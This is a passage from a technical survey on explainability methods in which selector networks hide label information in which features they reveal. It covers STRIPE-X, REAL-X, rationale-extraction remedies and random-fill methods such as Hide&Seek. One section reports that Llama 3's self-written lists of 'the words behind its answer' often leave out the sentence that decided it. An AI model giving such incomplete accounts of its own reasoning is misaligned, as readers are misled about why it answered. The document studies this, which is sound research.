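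Each picture in the image experiment had four patches, two on the left showing a colour and two on the right showing animals. If the colour was blue, the label depended on whether the upper animal was a dog, and if it was red, on whether the lower animal was a dog. The evaluators trained on 8,000 of these pictures, and the scores come from another 10,000. Higher is better in every column.

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
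|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Encodes by position | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Encodes by prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Encodes by control flow | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two of the three encoding selections the same score as the correct explanation. EVAL-X ranked the correct explanation first but ranked those two encoding selections above the selection that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X scored all three encoding selections below −0.69 and the two non-encoding selections above −0.69.

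Puli and colleagues then ran REAL-X, allowing it to show one patch. It made the same choice as the selector that encodes by control flow on every image in the dataset, so the bottom row of the table also gives its scores. In the simulated data, where it could show one feature, it matched that encoding on at least 80% of inputs. A complete match was unlikely with the coins, because showing either a or b gives the same score when they agree.

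This is good evidence that random-mask training rewards encoding when the budget is too small, but REAL-X could not have succeeded in these tests, because the correct explanation needs two patches or two coins and REAL-X could show only one. In the simulation, the researchers also computed the best choice for each possible input directly (after rounding continuous features) instead of training a selector network, which tests REAL-X's objective but not its training. Allowing two features would have given the method a chance to show the colour, and by the earlier calculation for the coins, its objective would then favour doing so.

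In practice, nobody knows the right budget in advance. Jethani and colleagues looked for the shortest selection that keeps most of the accuracy. In the switch example, this would give a budget of one, because one coin keeps all of the accuracy.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations that Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote for its own answers. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film. The second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the adjectives, so it worked as a switch, like c in the coin example. Llama 3 had to judge the sentiment about the film and list the words behind its answer, including every word it had looked at.

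In over 70% of cases, the list contained the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, Llama 3 listed only "hollow". When the second sentence swapped the adjectives, the model listed "resplendent" instead. Readers of these lists would conclude that a single adjective determined the answer, but they would not know why it was that adjective.

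The five most common selection patterns covered 8,136 reviews, and the researchers estimated the scores on a held-out 1,017 of these. The EVAL-X score was −0.497, well above the floor of −0.69. The estimate of φ was 0.114, which lowered the STRIPE-X score to −2.78.

The prompt may have contributed to this, because it asked for as few words as possible and also for all the words that the model had looked at. Leaving out the second sentence satisfies the first request but not the second. Puli and colleagues tried one prompt on one model with highly artificial reviews, and their 2024 result is weak evidence of how often today's much stronger models do the same. The test is easy to repeat because it needs only the model's answers and its lists of words.

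### Estimation errors and the choice of α

STRIPE-X inherits the errors of EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example with two pure-noise features. A badly trained evaluator always predicts 1 when given one of them and 0 when given the other. A selector can then get a perfect EVAL-X score by showing whichever noise feature produces the correct prediction. They believe a milder version of this happened in the retinal photograph experiment by Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, in which short explanations outscored the complete images. They suggest better-calibrated evaluators as a remedy.

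The estimate of φ can also be far too low. If every photograph in the dogs-and-cats test were easy to recognise, and both colours and both animals were equally common, the true φ would be about 0.22 for encoding by control flow and 0.69 for encoding by position. The published scores imply estimates of 0.023 and 0.26. With such low estimates, α must be large to lower the encoding selections' scores far enough. In the image test, α has to be above about 12 to bring the scores of all three encoding selections below −0.69, whereas 2.5 is enough in the coin example, where φ is exact.

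A very large α causes the opposite problem. The correct explanation of the images doesn't encode, but its estimated φ was about 0.002 instead of zero. At an α of around 170, this small error would push its score below −0.69 too. An α of 20 worked in these experiments, where the researchers already knew which selections encoded. Someone with an unfamiliar selector and a new dataset wouldn't know this, so they couldn't check their choice of α the same way.

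Exact estimates wouldn't solve this completely. The proof of strong detection shows that for any given pair of selections, one that encodes and one that doesn't, some α ranks them correctly. The α needed depends on the pair and grows without limit as φ approaches zero. Suppose a selector nearly always shows a but follows the switch on a tiny fraction of inputs. Its φ is close to zero, so for any fixed α we can make that fraction small enough that the selector scores about −0.61, above the −0.69 of a selector that always shows c. Such slight encoding may be harmless, but no single α ranks every such pair as strong detection requires.

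Users also may not want that ranking. Always showing c reveals nothing about the label, yet a strong detector must rank it above a selection that shows the coin the label copied and leaves out only the switch. A doctor might well find the second selection more useful, if warned that it was incomplete. STRIPE-X is more convincing as a test for hidden information than as a measure of explanation quality.

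Puli and colleagues propose training selectors to maximise STRIPE-X but did not try it. Such training would reward selections that exploit errors in the estimate of φ as well as errors in EVAL-X, so φ would need re-estimating as the selector changed, much as the mask classifier does in instance weighting.

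## Rationale extraction from text: stopping selectors from creating false correlations

STRIPE-X has to estimate how much a selection encodes, and the estimate can be far off. Researchers who work with text have a simpler check, in which they compare the words the selector picks with the words people mark as justifying the label. The tests on L2X lacked this check.

Rationale extraction is feature selection with words as the features. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced it in 2016, two years before L2X. A selector, usually called a generator in this literature, picks words from a review, and a predictor classifies the review from those words, called the rationale. The loss typically combines the prediction loss with two penalties. One keeps the share of selected words close to a target such as 10%. The other increases with each switch between selected and hidden neighbours,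 so that the selector picks phrases instead of scattered words.

Joint training is still the usual approach. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, train both networks on one loss and replace each hidden word with a zero vector, which they say guarantees that only the selected words contribute to the prediction. This removes the content of the hidden words, but the choice of which words to hide can still carry information. Their method also trains a small model to copy the selections of a larger, jointly trained one, so the small model will also learn any code those selections contain.

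### Reviews with the evidence marked

The most common test data are beer reviews, with separate ratings for appearance, aroma and palate, and hotel reviews, with ratings for location, service and cleanliness. The training reviews have only labels, but in the test sets people marked the relevant words in 805 to 936 beer reviews and 200 hotel reviews per aspect. On average, they marked 8.5% to 18.5% of the text, depending on the aspect.

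Precision is the share of selected words that people also marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the selector found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. For the appearance of beers, people marked 18.5% of the words, so a selector that picks 10% can reach an F1 of at most about 70%. Picking 10% of the words at random would score about 13%.

### A correlation that the data do not contain

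Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how a selector can create a correlation between a meaningless token and a label even when the two are unrelated in the data. In one example, the selector chose only a full stop as the rationale for a positive rating of a beer's appearance.

For example, in a made-up set of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, the word "the" occurs equally often in both classes, but the selector selects it more often in positive reviews.

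| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "the" | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Contain "the", and the selector shows it | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Contain "the", but the selector hides it | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Do not contain "the" | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The predictor learns about "the" only from the second row, so it treats the word as a sign of a positive review. Liu and colleagues describe this as confusing P(Y|Z) with P(Y|Z, g), where Z is the selected text and g is the selector. It is the same sampling bias that Bai and colleagues explained with the uranium miners. Training then pushes the selector to show "the" in even more positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation.

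Instance weighting can miss this code because its mask classifier receives only the positions of the visible words, not the words themselves, and "the" appears in different positions in different reviews. If the visible positions are equally common in both classes, every weight is 1. Random masks prevent the code because they show "the" equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the predictor learns the correct 50%.

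To show that the problem is real, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review, with no reward for helping the predictor. On the aroma reviews, a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on complete reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so the fragments seem to contain little evidence of the label.

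However, this is weak evidence of a code. The selector had no incentive to create one. A code would also work on new reviews, because the selector would apply it there too, but the first predictor did much worse on them. That predictor more likely memorised which fragments went with which labels. The 58% may also be too low, because the second predictor had never seen fragments.

### An attacker that looks for the code

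Their remedy, called A2I, adds a third network, the attacker, which also selects words from the review but is trained to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that "the" means positive, the attacker can select "the" from a negative review. The predictor then learns to treat whatever the attacker selects as uninformative.

With a for the attacker's mask and two possible labels, the new losses are

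attacker loss = −log q(wrong label | x⊙a)

extra predictor loss = −½ log q(positive | x⊙a) − ½ log q(negative | x⊙a)

The extra loss is lowest when the predictor gives each label 50%. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the selector and predictor on the ordinary joint loss, and the predictor on the extra loss as well.
2. Freeze both and update the attacker.

The attacker has a limit on how many words it selects but no penalty for scattering them, because Liu and colleagues expect meaningless patterns to be scattered.

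A2I changes the predictor's loss and trains it on extra masked inputs. Unlike random-mask training, it also keeps training the predictor on the selector's own masks, so some of the code can survive. Suppose the selector shows "the" in all 80 positive reviews that contain it and in no negative ones. Ordinary joint training would push the predictor's probability of a positive label to 100% whenever it sees "the". In A2I, the attacker also shows "the" in the 80 negative reviews that contain it, and the extra loss has a target of 50% for each, so the predictor's total loss is lowest at 75%.

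The same calculation gives a higher figure for real evidence, 93% if "gorgeous" occurs in 60 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. A2I therefore makes the code less rewarding than real evidence but doesn't remove the reward. To show that the extra loss does no serious harm, Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor's confidence in real evidence stays at 75% or more. Their proof uses only how often the word occurs in each class, so the 75% lower limit also applies to "the".

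In practice, the predictors seem to have resisted the attacker better than this. On the beer reviews, an attacker trained against a predictor from ordinary joint training could usually flip the predicted label. With A2I, it succeeded about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. But a successful attack doesn't prove there was a code, because the attacker may have found real criticism in a positive review.

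### Results by dataset and encoder

Liu and colleagues tested three types of encoder, the part of each network that turns the input into vectors. The GRU is a small recurrent network, BERT is a larger language model pretrained on general text, and the GCN works on graphs, where the task is to find the nodes that determine a graph's class. They also added A2I to FR, an earlier method in which the selector and predictor share one encoder. The text F1 scores are for selections of about 10% of the words.

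| Data | Encoder | Joint training | With A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | GRU | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | GRU | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | GRU | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | GRU | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | GRU | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | GRU | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
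| Beer, appearance | BERT | 20.0 | – | 26.4 | 33.6 |
| Beer, aroma | BERT | 27.6 | – | 34.8 | 40.5 |
| Beer, palate | BERT | 22.8 | – | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| BA2Motifs (graphs) | GCN | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| GOODMotif (graphs) | GCN | 43.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

A2I improved agreement with the human marks in every comparison, but this improvement would not have been visible in classification accuracy. On hotel service, joint training was 97.5% accurate and A2I was 97.0% accurate, although A2I's F1 score against the human marks was almost 14 points higher.

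Each text result comes from a single random seed, and the gains shrank in a second comparison by an overlapping team. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, reported averages with standard deviations for selections of about 15%. A2I's average gain over joint training on the six GRU datasets was about 1.5 points, compared with 6.4 in the table above. Part of the original gain came from weak baselines. On hotel service, A2I scored 47.1 in both comparisons, while joint training rose from 33.5 to 46.8. The 33.5 was copied from an earlier paper.

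BERT's selections agreed much less with people than the GRU's did, although BERT is the stronger language model. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to BERT's final layers, where the vectors for different words in a text become so similar that the selector cannot easily separate important words from unimportant ones. A powerful predictor can then predict accurately from the wrong words.

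### Replacing selected words at random

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, add randomness between the selector and the predictor by replacing some of the selected words with random words from the vocabulary during training. A word's chance of being replaced depends on its TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. The word with the highest score in a text is never replaced, while words like "the" are the most likely to be replaced. Most of the replacement words don't point strongly to a label.

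Like random masks, noise injection changes the data that the predictor sees, but it changes the words rather than which positions are visible. A code based on positions, such as showing the first word for positive reviews and the last word for negative ones, would be unaffected. The code based on "the" would still partly work. If noise removes half of the appearances of "the" regardless of the label, 75% of the remaining ones are still in positive reviews. The code works less often, which lowers the selector's reward for using it.

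Storek and colleagues started from A2R, a method with an additional predictor that receives the whole text weighted by soft attention, and gave it a BERT selector. Because BeerAdvocate had asked for the beer dataset to be withdrawn, they built a new benchmark, USR, with 40,000 film reviews for training and 2,000 human-annotated ones for testing. They averaged their results over five seeds.

| Data | F1 without noise | F1 with noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
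|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, selector's BERT fixed | 30.0 | 30.5 | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| USR, selector's BERT trainable | 27.6 | 33.3 | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| ERASER film reviews | 36.4 | 38.6 | 84.0% | 85.7% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 19.3 | 23.8 | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 36.7 | 39.5 | 82.1% | 78.2% |

The USR results fit the idea that noise discourages codes. Making the selector more powerful lowered its agreement with people when there was no noise, but raised that agreement when there was. However, the selector sometimes learned to skip common words, such as "film", that belonged in the rationale.

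Other teams found smaller benefits. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, added noise to A2R. F1, measured over a range of selection lengths, rose from 43.3 to 44.0 on film reviews and fell from 28.7 to 27.5 on scientific abstracts. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, noise improved on joint training by 0.8 points on average. They also point out that if a random replacement happens to help the predictor, the selector wrongly gets credit for the word that was replaced and learns to pick it.

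### Random masks on beer reviews

*Exploring Practical Gaps* also tests random-mask pretraining. On the appearance reviews, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor for 300 epochs on randomly selected words, froze it, and trained a selector for another 300. They report that the model did not work at all and attribute this to too little signal in the random selections.

By contrast, Bai and colleagues succeeded on IMDB and Yelp, where evidence of the overall rating appears throughout each review. A beer review has only a few phrases about appearance, and praise for the taste is a distraction. The average annotated review has about 126 words, 23 of them marked. A random fifth of the review would include about five of the marked words, separated from their context. The success of pretraining therefore seems to depend more on how widely the evidence is spread than on whether the data are text or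 images. A larger predictor, or one trained with a mixture of mask sizes, might still have learned something from these reviews.

Their compromise, VER, randomises only part of the mask. During training, it hides each selected word with probability p and reveals the same number of hidden words elsewhere in the review. The comparison below uses p = 0.3 and reports average F1 scores with a GRU.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
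|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 66.5 | 65.8 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| Noise injection | 66.8 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| A2I | 67.1 | 67.6 | 55.8 | 53.1 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| VER | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.9 | 56.1 | 48.0 | 38.3 |

VER had the highest score on every dataset. The standard deviations were often between 2 and 5 points, so its leads on aroma and service are uncertain.

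VER's gains probably come more from better coverage than from removing codes. Liu and colleagues found that after about 100 epochs of joint training, the selector hardly changed its choices between updates, so the predictor saw almost the same words every time. VER gives the predictor nearby alternatives to learn from. In the made-up reviews, with 15% of the words selected and p = 0.3, reviews with "the" visible would still be positive 71% of the time, down from 75%.

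### Training the predictor on complete texts

Other methods use the full text to keep the predictor from learning false correlations created by the selector. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) adds a module, pretrained on full texts, which checks that the selected words still match the original. Yuan and colleagues train the predictor on both the full text and the selected words, and add a term that compares the two losses. They also use BERT's first seven layers as the selector and its last five as the predictor, and make the selector discard words in stages.

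With BERT and 10% of the words selected, the PLMR method scored 56.8 on appearance, 64.0 on aroma and 50.2 on palate, while joint training scored 25.2, 32.0 and 29.7. PLMR still scored 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1 without the full-text losses, so most of the gain came from changing the selector. The split could also create another leak if the predictor receives the seventh layer's vectors instead of the words themselves, because each selected word's vector would already contain information from the rest of the review.

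Brinner and Zarrieß go further and train their classifier only on complete texts. The selector learns to pick words that preserve the classifier's output for the correct label and leave the remaining words uninformative. As with random-mask training, the classifier cannot learn a code from the selector's masks. However, it also never learns to handle missing words, so the selector can exploit its odd reactions to them. The selector can also still steer the classifier. The two share one network, so training the selector may alter the classifier indirectly, which freezing the classifier would prevent.

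On film reviews, when selecting as many words as people had marked, the method reached an F1 of 54.4, compared with 50.8 for joint training. On the abstracts, the scores were 41.6 and 27.0. Some of this gain comes from choosing words separately for each class and from a formula that favours long passages, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of full-text training alone.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, instead train the selector and predictor separately, using a genetic search, so that neither can dominate the other early on. The selector's masks could still carry hidden information if the predictor learns from them.

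### What agreement with people can reveal

Correct predictions from words that people consider irrelevant are a warning sign. Yuan and colleagues counted such cases for BERT with joint training on the aroma reviews. In 12.4% of test reviews, the prediction was right although the selector had found at most 20% of the marked words and at least half of its selection was punctuation or words such as articles and pronouns. When they required only 30% of the selection to be punctuation or such words, the figure rose to 47.7%, but ordinary sentences easily contain that many.

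Some of these predictions may have been right without any code. In the version of the data that A2I's tests used, 97% of the annotated aroma reviews are positive, so a predictor that usually answers "positive" will usually be right. For the same reason, the beer scores barely reflect how a selector handles negative reviews. A selector could pick sensible words for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones, and its score would hardly drop.

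A selector can also disagree with human annotators without having created a false correlation. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, give the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so the selector gains little by finding the other half, and its recall stays low. Storek and colleagues also found that annotators of film reviews were inconsistent, with some marking a few short phrases and others marking several whole sentences.

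High agreement with human annotations can't rule out leakage, because people mark the evidence that supports the label. In a positive review with some criticism, they mark the praise, and a selector that steers the predictor would also show the praise. Agreement also doesn't prove that the predictor depends on the selected words. In Brinner and Zarrieß's test on film reviews, joint training agreed with people better than Shapley values did (F1 of 50.8 versus 42.6). Yet removing the words that joint training ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct label by only 0.21 on average, slightly less than the 0.24 for words ranked at random.

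Researchers can also test the predictor directly by giving it the words people marked. On some of the hotel datasets, the jointly trained predictor was much less accurate with these words than with those its own selector chose. Liu and colleagues blame the narrow range of selections it had seen in training, but a code passed from selector to predictor would produce the same gap. Scoring both sets of words with EVAL-X could help separate the two explanations. For the beer reviews, though, EVAL-X would have to learn from random masks, and pretraining on such masks failed there.

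## Filling hidden features with random draws instead of a blank

Random-mask pretraining failed on the beer reviews, probably because the random selections contained too little evidence to learn from. Joint training avoids this problem because the predictor learns from the features it will later receive, but the two networks can end up using the pattern of blanks as a code. Filling each gap with a plausible random value makes the pattern much harder to read, so the networks might be able to train together safely. In the café example, the predictor would always receive a temperature, but on some days it would be another day's.

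Filling hidden features with a blank can reveal which ones are hidden, and that pattern alone can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* reports a CIFAR-10 test in which a network that received only masks, without any pixel values, classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that received complete images. The masks came from standard methods that rank pixels by importance, so no selector had been trained to encode the class in them. A second network could identify pixels filled with a constant almost without error.

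The paper's own fill estimates each hidden pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes filled pixels much harder to spot. It also made evaluations more consistent. Eight explanation methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant fill and retrained classifiers, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61.

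### Averaging over the hidden values

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, start from what an ideal predictor would do with hidden features. It would average its predictions over all the values they might have:

P(y | x_S) = Σ P(y | x_S, x_H) · P(x_H | x_S)

where the sum covers every possible set of hidden values, x_H. Their framework, LEX, approximates this by drawing hidden values at random and averaging the predictor's outputs for the completed inputs. Statisticians call this multiple imputation. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all fit the framework with zero as the fill, so the researchers could change the fill and keep everything else the same.

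The first tests used S1 to S3, the synthetic datasets from the REAL-X experiments, where x₁₁ is the control-flow feature. The features are independent, so the correct distribution for the random draws is known exactly. Each selector had to pick a fixed number of the 11 features, with budgets from two to nine. On S1 and S3, joint training with random draws selected better features than joint training with zeros or a random-mask predictor with zeros, once the budget was close to five, the most features an example can need. On S2 it was usually better with budgets above five, but its results varied more. With random draws, the selector also picked x₁₁ as soon as the budget had room for all the relevant features.

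The second test used pictures of a handwritten digit and an item of clothing, side by side in random order. The label was the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing was a mistake. When the selector could show about 10% of the pixels, filling the hidden ones with random draws from a fitted model of the images led to fewer mistakes than filling them with zeros, with or without a random-mask predictor.

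This test also exposed a weakness of random-mask predictors. When hidden pixels were set to −1, the selector picked pixels that formed the shape of the digit in both halves of the picture, even the half showing clothing. Senetaire and colleagues call this cheating. The predictor had not been trained on such masks, but it had learned to recognise digits, and a digit-shaped mask looks like a digit. A selector can therefore pass information through the mask even if it and the predictor have not learned a code together.

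Random draws gave no clear advantage in a third test, which involved detecting smiles in photographs and counted the area around the mouth as the correct selection. The researchers trained the predictor first and then froze it, whether the fill was random or constant. This already prevents the selector and predictor from jointly learning to encode information in the mask, which may be why the fill mattered less.

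They also argue that constants make prediction harder, because the ideal predictor has to change abruptly when a feature equals the constant. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) suggests that this may matter little for strong models. It reports experiments that removed 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets and compared four ways of filling the gaps. Better fills barely helped XGBoost, the strongest predictor, though they helped a simple neural network more. A flexible model can learn that a constant means "missing". This is harmless when values go missing at random, but a selector trained with the model can exploit it by passing information through its choice of which features to hide. The main reason to use random draws is therefore to prevent this, since any gain in accuracy may be small.

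### How Hide&Seek works

Hide&Seek, the 2026 method by Ellinson and colleagues, mixes each feature with a random value instead of either showing or hiding it:

z = m⊙x + (1−m)⊙x̂

The mask m is soft, and x̂ contains a random value for each feature, drawn separately from that feature's values in the training data. If a feature's mask value is 0.8, the predictor receives 80% of the real value plus 20% of the random one. Features with mask values above 0.5 count as selected.

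Every step is smooth, so ordinary gradients can train both networks on one loss:

loss = −log q(y | z) + (λₜ/d) · (sum of the mask values)

Here d is the number of features, T is the total number of training rounds, and λₜ = (t/T)² · λ_max is the sparsity weight in round t. Halfway through training, this weight is only a quarter of its final value, so the networks can learn to predict before the sparsity penalty pushes them strongly to drop features.

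The random values also keep the soft mask meaningful. If the fill were zero, the selector could show 1% of every feature with almost no penalty, and the predictor could recover the original values by multiplying by 100. Rescaling would not remove the noise that a random fill adds.

But a feature that does not count as selected can still be useful to the predictor. If x₁₁ has a mask value of 0.4, for example, the mixed value has a correlation of 0.55 with the real one and the correct sign 69% of the time. This matters less if most mask values end up near 0 or 1, and Ellinson and colleagues report that the learned masks closely match the rules that generated the labels.

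Much of the method's success depends on how the sparsity weight rises during training. Averaged over six synthetic datasets, Hide&Seek found 98% of the relevant features when the weight rose quadratically, but only 78% when it rose linearly. INVASE and REAL-X found about 92% and 93%, more than Hide&Seek did with the linear schedule.

### Why a blank rewards hiding a control-flow feature

Ellinson and colleagues prove that when hidden features are replaced with a blank, the complete explanation does not minimise the usual joint loss if it includes a control-flow feature, which matters only through the range it falls in. A selector that shows every relevant feature can be changed to hide the control-flow feature whenever it falls in one particular range, with a predictor that treats the blank as that range. The predictions stay the same, but the loss falls by λ times the probability of the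 range, where λ is the penalty per selected feature.

Zero works as the blank because a continuous feature such as x₁₁ is almost never exactly zero. Only the sign of x₁₁ matters, and this code hides the feature 50% of the time.

INVASE selected x₁₁ about 51% of the time, which is close to this figure but doesn't prove that it learned this particular code. Ellinson and colleagues note that training may miss the code or produce another that hides the feature more often. On S1 to S3, a code based on the other visible features could hide x₁₁ every time. In single runs on correlated versions of these datasets, INVASE's average selection rate ranged from 6% to 84%.

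L2X's 58% is even weaker evidence of a code, because L2X selected five of the 11 features and random choice would include x₁₁ 45% of the time. On S1, its selections were no better than chance. It found 44% of the relevant features, compared with 45% for random choice, and 65% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 64%.

Hide&Seek matched REAL-X's median of 100% on x₁₁ and was better at finding the other relevant features. The first number in each cell is the percentage of relevant features selected, and the second is the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant. S1 to S3 switch between formulas A, B and C, which are used here on their own.

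| Labels | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 9 |
| Formula B | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 4 |
| Formula C | 99, 0 | 91, 0 | 82, 1 |
| S1 | 99, 4 | 90, 4 | 98, 15 |
| S2 | 97, 3 | 83, 1 | 88, 9 |
| S3 | 98, 4 | 90, 9 | 91, 4 |

Training INVASE on a million examples instead of 10,000 did not solve its problem. It found 90%, 84% and 90% of the relevant features on S1, S2 and S3, almost exactly as before. This is expected if the loss itself rewards hiding x₁₁.

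Training and explaining 10,000 examples took 5 seconds with Hide&Seek, 76 seconds with REAL-X and 79 minutes with INVASE. Some of this difference comes from the settings. Hide&Seek has about 3,000 parameters, REAL-X 57,000 and INVASE 100,000. Hide&Seek also updated its networks 500 times, compared with about 5,000 for REAL-X.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the fill, because Hide&Seek also has soft masks and a rising sparsity weight, and Ellinson and colleagues did not test the same model with a blank. The synthetic experiment by Senetaire and colleagues is better evidence for the fill, since little else changed between its versions.

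### Credit records, extra features and digits

Ellinson and colleagues also used records of 30,000 credit card customers, with labels generated by the same formulas. Age served as the control-flow feature, and the other ten features, such as bills from successive months, were strongly correlated. In another test, they added 89 columns of noise to the original synthetic data. The table gives median F1 scores over 20 runs for selecting the correct features.

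| Labels | Credit, Hide&Seek | Credit, INVASE | Credit, REAL-X | 100 features, Hide&Seek | 100 features, INVASE | 100 features, REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 99 | 100 | 86 | 90 | 0 | 48 |
| Formula B | 67 | 100 | 59 | 96 | 100 | 72 |
| Formula C | 100 | 99 | 69 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| S1 | 74 | 57 | 62 | 66 | 53 | 68 |
| S2 | 81 | 74 | 66 | 77 | 63 | 68 |
| S3 | 71 | 62 | 52 | 70 | 84 | 68 |

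On the credit records, Hide&Seek had the highest score whenever there was a control-flow feature, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. INVASE won by 33 points on formula B, which has no control-flow feature. That formula appears to use four consecutive monthly bills, which are so similar that Hide&Seek may have lost little accuracy by substituting one for another.

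With 100 features, INVASE also beat Hide&Seek on S3, by 14 points. INVASE scored 0 on formula A because its penalty was badly chosen, and it scored 100 with a lower penalty. Averaging ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the features, raised the scores to 73 on S1, 79 on S2 and 75 on S3.

In predicting which customers actually defaulted, Hide&Seek had an AUROC of 0.770 and INVASE 0.771, so Hide&Seek's advantage in predicting the generated labels did not carry over to the real ones.

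Hide&Seek consistently marked the left arcs that distinguish MNIST 3s from 8s, and every method was at least 99.1% accurate on these digits. The random fill may be easy to detect on such images, because drawing each pixel separately produces speckle, while real strokes are smooth. A predictor could therefore learn to distinguish real areas from filled ones. The experiment did not test whether this happened.

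### Where the random values come from

Hide&Seek fills each hidden feature with a draw from that feature's own distribution, ignoring how features depend on one another. Suppose two features are always equal, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and neither is related to the label. A selector that can infer the label from the rest of the input shows both features for label 0 and hides one for label 1. The random fill makes the pair disagree in half of the label 1 cases, which never happens in the real data. A predictor given only this pair can then get 75% of the labels right instead of 50%.

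Drawing from the conditional distribution, P(x_H | x_S), would prevent this because it would always copy the visible feature. In *Missing Data Imputation by Reducing Mutual Information with Rectified Flows*, Yu, Ying and colleagues (2025) prove that when gaps in the data are unrelated to the values, the fill that best hides where the gaps were in each round of their method is a draw from this distribution.

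Conditional draws, however, need a model of the data, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that they inherit that model's errors. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) adds that they change what an explanation measures. The explanation then reflects what the visible features imply about the hidden ones, as well as how the predictor uses each feature. In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated explanations based on separate draws as the clearest, although the paper warns that these draws make unrealistic combinations of feature values more common.

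Separate draws worked well on Ellinson and colleagues' correlated synthetic data. At every correlation from 0 to 0.9, Hide&Seek selected x₁₁ in at least 99.4% of cases, averaged over one run on each of S1 to S3. It also had the best average F1 score over the six datasets.

This is somewhat surprising, because a redrawn value should stand out when features are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, if the other ten features were all real, a redrawn x₁₁ would typically be about four times as far as the real x₁₁ from the value they predict. But in Hide&Seek, many of the other features are also mostly random, so the predictor has few reliable values to compare x₁₁ with.

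Ellinson and colleagues also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of features that preserve the correlations between them. Swapping any fixed set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. Knockoffs did no better than separate draws on any of the six datasets, and on S3 they lowered the percentage of relevant features found from 98% to 89%.

Knockoffs call for caution partly because they depend on the values they are supposed to hide. If all 11 features have pairwise correlations of 0.9 and the method treats them alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. The knockoff of a hidden feature therefore still gives a predictor a lot of information about the hidden value.

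### What random draws still leak

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if z has the same distribution as x, because the predictor then cannot distinguish real values from replacements. They say that conditional draws with a hard mask guarantee that the distributions match. To derive this, they multiply the distribution of the visible values by the conditional distribution of the hidden ones, which gives the distribution of x if the set of visible features is fixed.

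But the selector chooses which features to hide after looking at the values, so the visible values no longer follow their usual distribution. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this for knockoffs, where the swapping guarantee fails because the selection depends on the data. The same problem applies to their argument about conditional draws.

The three-coin game shows that even a perfect match between z and x would not be enough. The selector reveals one coin, and fresh tosses replace the other two. Because the coins are independent, drawing the replacements separately is the same as drawing them conditional on the revealed coin. The predictor receives three faces without knowing which one is real, and it learns from the selector's own choices.

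| Coin that the selector shows | Accuracy with blanks | Accuracy with fresh tosses | z distributed like x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coin 1 | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| A random coin | 75% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Coin 1 for heads majorities, coin 2 for tails | 100% | 62.5% | No |
| A random coin that agrees with the majority | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| The lowest-numbered coin that agrees | 100% | 87.5% | Yes |

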